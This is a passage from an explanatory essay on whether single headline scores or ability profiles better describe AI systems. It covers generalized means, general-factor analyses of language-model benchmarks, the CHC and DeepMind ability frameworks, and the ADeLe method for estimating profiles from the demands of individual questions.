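The arithmetic mean cannot distinguish the first system from the last. The other three means put them as far apart as the scores allow.

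Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so an average that lets strengths cancel out weaknesses exaggerates progress. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5, a 2025 model, an "AGI score" by averaging its scores in ten domains. Fourati recalculated it using different means. The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. These are generalized means with exponents (*p*) of 1, 0 and −1. Fourati proposes averaging the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and the older GPT-4 7%.

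Any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of a point. The result depends heavily on this replacement value. For the system with 75 in eight domains and 0 in two, a floor of one millionth of a point gives a geometric mean of 2, and a floor of one point gives 32. No test of memory or vision is precise enough to distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of one.

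Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, where two versions of the model got about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given the same model different scores.

Which mean is right depends on how a task uses the abilities. If each domain score is the chance of succeeding at a step that needs that ability, and the steps are independent, the system with 60 everywhere succeeds 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) on a task with one step in each of two domains. The system with 75 in eight domains and 0 in two succeeds 56% of the time if both steps fall in its strong domains, and never otherwise. Of the 45 possible pairs of domains, 28 lie within the strong eight, so the uneven system's average success rate across all pairs is 35%, almost the same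 as the even system's.

So neither system is better in general. But a user who knows where the uneven system's two zeros are can give it only the tasks it is good at, and will do much better with it than with the even one. The user cannot learn where the zeros are from the arithmetic mean or a stricter one. Fourati's measure would lower the uneven system's score, which is at least a warning, but the score would be the same whether the zeros were in memory and vision or in mathematics and speech.

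Strengths can offset weaknesses when someone can divide up the work or supply what is missing. A man with a poor memory can keep a notebook, and a company can use a separate speech-recognition program to transcribe spoken questions for a language model. The weakest ability limits performance when the task can't be done without it. Poor vision can limit children's performance in this way on the test that Chokron analysed.

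The Intelligence Index is often strict within a task. A change to a program in FrontierCode scores zero if it fails any essential check, and a task in Terminal-Bench-Science counts only if the result passes every test. But high scores on some benchmarks can fully offset low scores on others, so a model that failed every coding task could in principle still score 75.

### The case for a headline score

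Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but is confident that it is a more useful summary than any other metric. People need a summary because there are too many results to read. The firm's site covers 734 models and the index has ten components, counting accuracy and non-hallucination separately, so the full results would contain more than 7,000 numbers. Most readers want to know which five models to look at first, and an average is a reasonable way to find them.

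An average is also less noisy than its parts. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5.5 by 63% to 59%. With only 70 tasks, a gap of four points comes to about three tasks, and a slightly different choice of tasks could have reversed it. Such accidents partly cancel out across benchmarks. If every component had the same random error *e*, and the errors were independent, the error of the index would be *e* times the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

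√(4 × 0.10² + 3 × 0.15² + 3 × 0.05²) × *e* ≈ 0.34*e*

The index would be about three times as precise as a typical component. This is a serious advantage over profiles, whose separate scores rest on fewer tasks, but it applies only to random error. If the software that runs several of the benchmarks handicaps one model, it will lower that model's score on each of them, and the errors will not cancel.

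The index is less good for comparisons over time, which are often given as a reason for having a single number. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on September 3, 2026. With new versions of the index, its score was 53 by the end of the month and 57 on the fifth version. A reader who compared scores from different months could easily have concluded that progress had reversed.

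The order of the models can change too. In September, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53. Four weeks later, on the new set of benchmarks, Astra was seven points ahead. Some updates change less. When Artificial Analysis (2026) improved its grading in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. The firm also held back some changes to keep the index stable while several major models came out. But if models master the tests, it will eventually have to replace them.

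Evaluators can make headline scores comparable over time by statistically estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, on one scale. Models then need not all have taken the same tests. Epoch AI uses such a method for its Capabilities Index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index of this kind alongside the fifth version of its main index. The best-known headline score, however, is mostly not comparable over time.

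### Whether a table of results is already a profile

The last defence of the headline score is that nobody has to rely on it, because the component results are public. This is a good reply to the objection about dilution. Artificial Analysis itself published everything needed to work out the difference between Opus 5.5 and Argon. It also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, medicine, finance and engineering.

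Some people already call such results a profile. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language-model designs shows each model's total on the Intelligence Index next to a "profile" of four scores, for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The word is correct in its plainest sense, since these are separate scores for one system, shown side by side.

They would not work as a clinical profile, though. The "general" score still combines accuracy with non-hallucination, so it would obscure the difference between Opus 5.5 and Argon almost as much as the full index does. The indexes by field reuse the same tests. AA-Briefcase, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf all count towards both the Legal Index and the Economics Index, so a model that is bad at long documents may look bad at both law and economics for that reason alone.

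Using all the component scores would avoid the averaging, but you could not always tell from them why a model did badly. To finish a business project in AA-Briefcase, a model has to find the right files, understand them, plan the work and write up the result. A low score could come from a failure at any of these steps and, as with a low score on an IQ subtest, finding out which would take narrower tests.

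The results sometimes contain a better profile than the table shows. On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Both models got 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Opus 5.5 got 58% and GPT-6 Astra got 50%. Artificial Analysis only had to sort the questions by the ability they were meant to test to find that the whole difference came from the knowledge questions.

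## The general factor: why one score can still predict a great deal

The argument's third premise is that an AI system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. An obvious objection is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Psychologists have argued over the same problem in people for more than a century. At first sight, the figures support ability profiles less for AI models than for people.

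### Extracting a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that one score is no help in predicting the other and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, g, contributes to performance on all the tests.

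To extract a general factor, statisticians first put every test on the same scale by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component, and if all its weights are positive, it serves as a general factor. The second component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis is a similar method, but it models only what the tests share.

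The first component's share of the variance, or spread in scores, depends mainly on how strongly the tests correlate. If all *K* tests correlate equally, at *r*, the share is

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the general factor explains 55% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a range of 40% to 60% for people. Saying that a general factor explains half the variance therefore means little more than that the tests correlate at about 0.5. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. With four tests and the same correlation, it would be 63%, without any change in the people tested.

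The general factor leaves half the variance in test scores unexplained, so a single score can miss a deficit. Predicting a person's score on one test from the general factor would typically produce an error of √0.5, or 0.71 standard deviations, which is about 11 points on the IQ scale. The factor also does not prove that general intelligence exists. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity, which is well established, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Thomson offered a rival explanation in 1916, that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes.

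### General factors in AI models

To run the same analysis on AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, but models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. The sample was small, though, and the three-factor solution fitted the data rather poorly.

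Ilić and Gignac had a far larger sample and expected to find four groups of abilities beneath a general factor. They found the general factor, but only one group beneath it, which combined knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the figure for people.

Those models are long out of date, but two analyses from 2026 also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used results published by Artificial Analysis. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five benchmarks in his main analysis.

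| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, by one factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, by one component |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports a lower figure from a more varied set of tests. The first component explains about half the variance, much as in people. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and doing office tasks but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

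The range of tests probably explains some of the disagreement between these studies. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and their three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more, so those three were nearly equivalent to a single test. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly attributes the conflict between three factors and one to studies that did not meet the preconditions for this kind of analysis, such as using tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

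Even a strong general factor leaves sizeable errors. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, models' scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the general factor explains 65.6% of the variance, a prediction from it will typically miss by

√(1 − 0.656) × 20 ≈ 12

percentage points.

### Size, family resemblance and the strongest models

Testing children aged 4 to 16 together would reveal a strong general factor in vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size, because all three increase with age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people of the same age, but studies of AI mostly pool models of different sizes and ages. The models Burnell and colleagues studied ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all three of their factors correlated with model size, at 0.49 to 0.70.

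Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so it accounts for about 29% of the variance in the factor. They had no figures for the quantity or quality of training data, which also affect performance.

Krakauer tried something closer to an age norm. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. A model that was good for its date on one benchmark was usually still good for its date on the others. The adjustment removes much of the effect of release date but not of model size, since companies often release large and small models together.

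The models are also not independent of one another, whereas people in a psychological study roughly are. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository, many of them slight variants of the same few, and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. Less strict selections of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results. So duplicates alone did not produce the factor, but even distinct models can learn from much the same internet text. Their developers also aim at the same well-known benchmarks, as Krakauer points out. Scores on those benchmarks would then rise together whether or not the underlying abilities were related.

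Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. The Claude component is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This matters for profiles because, in a contingent world, an ability that no developer works on can stay poor while the headline score rises.

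To test whether general capability extends to unfamiliar tasks, Epoch AI suggests a benchmark of something unusual that models have not trained on. The adapted clinical tests that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to ten models come fairly close to this. The models' average over three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests that it does. However, scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. I would be wary of the second figure because the sample is tiny and two of the models took the test with their reasoning switched off.

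The correlations may also be weaker among the strongest models, which buyers compare most often. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. He links the decline to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. But four models can yield at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

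A decline is also what you would expect from comparing models that are more alike. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at *r* across all models, and that you keep only a group whose scores on one of them spread *u* times as widely as before. The correlation within the group is then roughly

*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.46, although no model has become more specialised. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The lower correlation is the relevant one for someone choosing between this month's leading models, whatever its cause.

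Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is weaker than it looks, because it largely follows from the way the scores were calculated. After he subtracted the general factor from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The benchmarks have almost equal weights in the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, that forces the average correlation to about −1/4. It does not explain the positive correlations that remained between two benchmarks of difficult reasoning (0.59) and between school arithmetic and coding (0.53).

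### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

For all these doubts, a single dimension predicts benchmark results well. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had built an earlier aggregate measure in 2024, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a simpler approach that assumes nothing about how performance depends on the computing power used in training. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

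score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI's researchers fitted all the values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing those that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

The scale needs a fixed point, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of completing sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Their predicted scores on WinoGrande are

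1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) = 83%

1 / (1 + e^(−2.65)) = 93%

For the public index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. Capability also accounted for 85% of the variance in a measure from outside the index, the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. Individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62% of the variance in that measure. This is good evidence that an overall score can be more informative than most of the tests behind it, at least across models of widely different strength.

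However, the formula cannot represent a weakness that all models share. If every model were bad at following objects in a video, the fitting procedure would give the video benchmark a high difficulty. Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software would not reveal such a weakness either, because they use the same scale as the general index. A mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, so if all models were poor at mathematics, their mathematics scores would still look normal.

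### Perfect correlation with a shared weakness

Here are four invented models with scores in three abilities:

| Model | Language | Reasoning | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 4 | 38 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 5 | 45 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 6 | 52 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 7 | 59 |

The three abilities correlate perfectly, and the first component explains 100% of the variance. The average ranks the models correctly on every ability. Yet the best model fails 93% of the memory questions, and a reader could calculate that from its average of 59 only if someone had already published memory scores for the other models.

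The weakness disappears in the first step of the analysis, when the statistician subtracts each test's average and divides by its standard deviation. Model D is then 1.34 standard deviations above average in all three abilities, including memory. Human norms also hide weaknesses that nearly everyone shares. Hardly anyone can repeat a list of 50 digits after hearing it once, but no IQ score shows this as a weakness, because the average person gets an average score by definition.

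Conversely, four models that scored between 58 and 62 on every ability might show no correlation between abilities, yet the average would describe each of them very well. The general factor measures how strongly abilities correlate across systems, not how even they are within one system. The third premise can therefore hold even if one factor explains nearly all the variance.

The ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested show something like this. In one of the clinical tests, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that cannot contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when it also had a text description. The 11 people who took the test did about equally well with pictures and with text. Models generally did worse with pictures on all three clinical tests, although the best had a perfect score on an easy picture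 version of the box task. The models' overall scores on the clinical tests still correlated closely with their scores on standard benchmarks.

### Six systems with similar profiles

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used answers to about 19,500 benchmark questions to estimate eight abilities for six systems from Google and OpenAI. The profiles had similar shapes. Stored knowledge was the highest score for five of the six systems. Object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, was the lowest or second-lowest for all of them. On the study's logarithmic scale, knowledge averaged 5.6 and object permanence 0.3.

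In the published estimates, the correlation between two systems' eight scores averages 0.73 over all pairs of systems. The correlation between two abilities across the six systems averages about zero, and 13 of the 28 correlations are negative. These systems therefore share a profile shape without any clear sign of a general factor, which shows that a common shape does not depend on abilities rising and falling together. Six systems are far too few to overturn the results from hundreds of models, and many of the questions require several abilities at once, which makes the abilities hard to estimate separately.

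The similar shape of the systems' profiles also does not prove that they share a weakness. Prunty and colleagues defined levels of difficulty separately for each ability, and they do not assume that a level 4 in one is as demanding as a level 4 in another. If their scale for object permanence were harder than the rest, it would lower all six systems' scores on that ability and produce much the same shape. Only a comparison from outside the group, such as results from people, could settle this.

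The systems also differ more than the phrase "similar shapes" suggests. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano have almost the same average (2.79 and 2.75). Someone who saw only the averages would miss that GPT-4o-mini is much stronger in language (4.93 to 2.22) and GPT-5-nano is much stronger at integrating and controlling information (4.19 to 2.21).

Clinicians see this second kind of difference in TSC, where one person may struggle with planning and another of similar IQ with switching attention. A clinician cannot learn about the second person by testing the first. But if AI systems share a weakness, evaluators can find it by testing a few and warn users about the rest, though they will need to check whether new models still have it. The warning will not help a company choose between two systems that share the weakness, but it may well persuade the company to use neither for a job that depends on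 the missing ability.

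## Ability domains: three ways of building an AI profile

To find a weakness, evaluators first need a list of abilities to test. Clinicians use different lists for people. A Wechsler test has five domains, and StatPearls names eight. For AI systems, one group of researchers has adapted a theory of how people differ in intelligence, another has drawn on cognitive science more broadly, and others have started from the abilities each test question requires.

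### Domains from a theory of human intelligence

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, is the leading account of how human mental abilities are organised. Psychologists built it by applying factor analysis to more than a century of test results. If people who do well on one memory test also do better on other memory tests than their general ability would predict, then the memory tests share a factor of their own, and psychologists treat that factor as an ability.

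*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the resulting hierarchy, which has three levels. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated things, are at the bottom. The psychologist Kevin McGrew listed 16 broad abilities. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme, explicitly or implicitly.

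Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a long-standing goal of AI research that people had defined in many different ways. In their definition, an AGI matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. McGrew is one of the authors. They set aside the physical and sensory abilities on his list, such as smell and touch, and arrived at ten domains worth 10 points each:

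| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
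| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.

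The scores are also partly a matter of judgement. The definition describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting fixed questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and decide how many points to give it, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. They see the lack of fixed questions as an advantage, since graders can always use the best tests available at the time and developers cannot train a model on a fixed list of answers. However, profiles by different graders are hard to compare, which is also a drawback of flexible batteries in the clinic.

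CHC also does not specify how to divide the points within a domain. The ten points for on-the-spot reasoning consist of four for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people think), one for planning and one for adaptation. Adaptation is tested with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which neuropsychologists have long used and in which people must work out how to sort cards from feedback alone. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which lowered its total by only one point.

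Planning and adapting to a new rule account for 2 points out of 100 here, although they are close to the two abilities in which adults with TSC most often had a deficit in the 2016 study. Attention has no domain of its own. The closest match to the dual tasks that most of the children in the 2009 study struggled with is dual n-back, an exercise in which the system watches one stream and listens to another while looking for matches in both. It is one of two examples under a heading worth 2 points. An AI system with the typical difficulties of someone with TSC could therefore get a very good profile.

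### Ten scores and a total

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the domain scores in their profile and call the sum the AGI score. Their abstract gives the two totals but none of the domain scores. They warn that the total "could be misleading" because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which they compare to amnesia, so they recommend reporting the profile too. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, but in a sum, high scores in some domains can offset a low score in another.

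Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the method a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% for speed gets 9 points, which nearly offsets a complete inability to retain anything between sessions, although speed probably wouldn't make up for that in any job.

Fourati's stricter scoring of the same data, described earlier, cut GPT-5's total to 24% from the 58% reported in an earlier version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of zero on long-term memory storage and is otherwise the same. This would add just three points to the arithmetic mean but raise the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%, so a developer who wanted to raise the geometric mean would work on memory first.

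Fourati then applies the stricter means within each domain, and several scores fall sharply. GPT-5's score for auditory processing drops from 60% to about 1%, because it transcribed speech perfectly but scored zero for rhyme, rhythm and music. Its score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 19%, mainly because of the one missing point for card sorting. Fourati therefore considers even 24% optimistic.

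Strict scoring also makes the overall score depend more on how the domains are drawn. In an ordinary weighted sum, card sorting has the same effect whether it is a domain or a tenth of one, as long as it is worth one point. This is not true of a geometric mean. When card sorting is part of reasoning, its zero is averaged into a respectable 70% before the overall score is calculated. As a separate domain, it would add a second zero alongside memory and pull the whole score down. Anyone using a strict mean to expose weaknesses therefore has to be sure of the domains first.

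### Faculties from cognitive science

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March, does include attention and executive functions as separate abilities. (Burnell also led the 2023 study that found three factors in language models.) Eight of its ten "faculties" are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several of these together.

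The list is closer to neuropsychology than CHC is, because it draws on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, whereas CHC comes mainly from correlations between test scores. The list can include a faculty because brain damage impairs it separately from others, even if healthy people hardly differ in it.

Burnell and colleagues do not present the list as a definitive account of cognition. They think some parts of human cognition will probably be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have processes people lack. The composites also need careful interpretation, because a system that reasons badly will probably solve problems badly too, and treating these as two separate weaknesses would count the same one twice.

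The DeepMind researchers and Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed differently, in addition to using different names for abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the points. The DeepMind group leaves it off the list of abilities and proposes measuring it alongside everything else, because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking.

They also disagree about tools. Many AI systems look up facts in a search engine, or keep a long record of past work in their input instead of a lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", which hide a deficit. The DeepMind group would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. The same product could then have a severe memory deficit in one profile and a good memory in the other. Neither profile would be wrong, but a buyer would need to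 know whether the test included tools.

To fill in a profile, Burnell and colleagues propose testing the system on a broad set of tasks, giving the same tasks to people, and plotting where the system falls among the people tested. Each task should target a particular ability, and the tasks should vary in format and difficulty. The questions should be kept private ("held out") so that no system can train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results.

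The proposal has no overall score. If a system falls below the middle of the human group in even one faculty, the researchers say it has significant cognitive weaknesses and is likely to struggle with some real work.

### Tests for the missing faculties

The framework included profiles of three invented systems but no real ones. Burnell and colleagues judged that existing benchmarks were not good enough, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. A clinician would routinely test most of these abilities.

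Google held a public competition, announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the four missing faculties and of executive functions. Entries were due by mid-April 2026.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by the entrant zxsimon, describes how a two-person team won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, a set of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them later. In the battle games, the player has a team of three creatures and must find out which one does well against each opponent.

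The failures zxsimon reports look much like those a card-sorting test can reveal. A version of Claude Haiku spent five in-game days building a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small Chinese model, found its best match-up on the third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking the worse ones. By the time it committed to the best one, the game had reversed the match-ups, and the model did not look for new ones.

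All five people who tried the battle games found them trivial. This is useful to know because the Intelligence Index tends to drop such easy tests. But five people is a small sample, and the stories about Haiku and Qwen illustrate a weakness but don't show how common it is. Some models also lost the farm games through poor reasoning at the start, before any goal had changed. A low score on Turn Bench could therefore reflect poor reasoning, poor switching or both.

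*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers all five of the competition's faculties, with 98 items on learning, 90 on metacognition, 116 on social cognition, 60 on attention and 88 on executive functions. The executive function items include separate sets for inhibition and task switching. Its developers added another 72 items during the competition to test whether a model can judge its chances of being right before it answers. The model can answer directly for full credit if it is right, take a hint for half credit, or decline to answer for a quarter.

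The best choice depends on the model's chance of being right. With a 20% chance, answering earns an average of 0.20, so the model should decline and take 0.25. A hint is worth more than declining only if it raises the chance above 50%, since

0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25

A model that always answers directly will lose credit on the questions it is bad at, however confident it sounds. Zxsimon argues that it is better to observe a model's choices in this kind of test than to rely on its stated confidence, because the model may have learned to give sensible-looking confidence figures that don't affect what it does next.

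### Domains from the demands of each question

Writing new tests for every ability is slow. The ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method instead builds profiles from existing benchmarks (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., *Nature*, 2026).

Prunty and colleagues, whose method builds on ADeLe, explain the idea with a high jumper. If you know only that she cleared 85% of her jumps, you can't say whether she will clear two metres, because you don't know how high the bar was. With the height of each bar, you can work out how high she can jump and predict her next attempt. A benchmark score is like the 85%, and ADeLe adds the equivalent of the bar heights by rating how demanding each test item is.

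Experts first write a rubric for each ability, with levels of demand and examples of each level. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate thousands of benchmark questions on how much of each ability they require. Researchers compare these ratings with a system's right and wrong answers to find the level at which the system starts to fail. A single question can provide evidence about several abilities, so nobody has to sort the questions into subjects.

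Using one language model to judge the questions that will test others raises concerns. Prunty and colleagues reply that the judge only applies rules written by people, and that earlier studies have found good agreement between such judges and human experts.

For their own profiles, they chose 18 capabilities from the psychology and cognitive science literature, including several kinds of memory, planning, language, spatial reasoning and theory of mind. They left out specialist skills and looked for abilities that nearly all adults have, since employers take these for granted in people but can't in machines. Each rubric goes from 0 (not required) to 5 (very high). For theory of mind, solving a sudoku rates 0, and understanding why a child cries after dropping an ice cream rates 1.

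They then collected 19,576 questions from 22 benchmarks, with no benchmark supplying more than about a tenth of them. Two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated every question on all 18 capabilities. The researchers removed two capabilities on which the ratings disagreed, leaving 16, and averaged the two models' ratings for the rest. They also dropped questions with invalid ratings, leaving 19,535 questions.

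Sixteen was still too many to estimate separately, because demanding questions tend to demand many things at once. If every question that needs planning also needs spatial reasoning, a wrong answer cannot reveal which was missing. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged the capabilities whose demands rose and fell together across the questions:

| Dimension in the final profile | Capabilities it contains |
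|---|---|
| Semantic memory | Remembering facts |
| Episodic memory | Remembering events |
| Language | Communicating in words |
| Object permanence | Knowing that unseen things still exist |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind; recognising emotions |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning; seeing what things can be used for |
| Information integration and control | Working memory; cognitive flexibility; metacognition; pattern recognition |
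| Action planning and simulation | Planning; remembering procedures; imagining outcomes; spatial reasoning |

### A worked example

The statistical model behind the profiles starts by subtracting what a question demands from what the system can do:

margin = capability − demand

Both are on a logarithmic scale, so each extra level of demand multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7. The model then combines the margins for all the abilities that the question requires:

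*z* = *α* − ln(average of e^(−margin))

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The constant *α* is the same for every system. The exponentials make a negative margin count for far more than a positive one, so a system's weakest relevant ability largely determines the result.

Take an invented question that asks for the sequence of moves to rearrange a stack of blocks. Suppose that it has a demand of 3 for action planning, 2 for information integration and 1 for language, and ignore everything else. Here are the margins for two of the systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled:

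| Dimension | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 − 3 = 1.25 | 0.03 − 3 = −2.97 |
| Information integration and control | 4.90 − 2 = 2.90 | 2.21 − 2 = 0.21 |
| Language | 5.03 − 1 = 4.03 | 4.93 − 1 = 3.93 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro,

*z* = *α* − ln((0.287 + 0.055 + 0.018) / 3) = *α* + 2.12

and for GPT-4o-mini,

*z* = *α* − ln((19.49 + 0.81 + 0.02) / 3) = *α* − 1.91

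If *α* were 0, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have an 89% chance of success and GPT-4o-mini a 13% chance. A different *α* would change both figures, but Gemini's odds of success would always be more than 50 times GPT-4o-mini's.

The two systems are about equally good at language, which does GPT-4o-mini little good here. If the model simply averaged the margins, GPT-4o-mini would get

(−2.97 + 0.21 + 3.93) / 3 = 0.39

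and, with the same *α*, a 60% chance. So the choice between a near-minimum and an average, which matters so much for headline scores, comes up again inside the profile.

Prunty and colleagues made this choice by simulation. They invented 20 systems with known profiles, generated answers for them, and checked how well the method recovered the profiles under five settings, from a plain average to something close to the minimum. They chose the setting that did best for the dimension that was hardest to recover. The shape of the profiles estimated with this setting correlated at 0.92 with the shape of the true ones. This is a good check on the arithmetic, but the researchers used the same rule to generate the answers and to analyse them. They acknowledge that the simulation cannot establish whether abilities combine in this way when a system does a real task.

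### Profiles of six systems

To get a real profile, the researchers run the calculation in reverse and look for the capabilities that best explain which questions a system got right and wrong. These are the estimates for the six systems:

| Dimension | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 2.95 |
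| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 2.59 | 4.32 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 4.93 | 2.22 | 4.07 |
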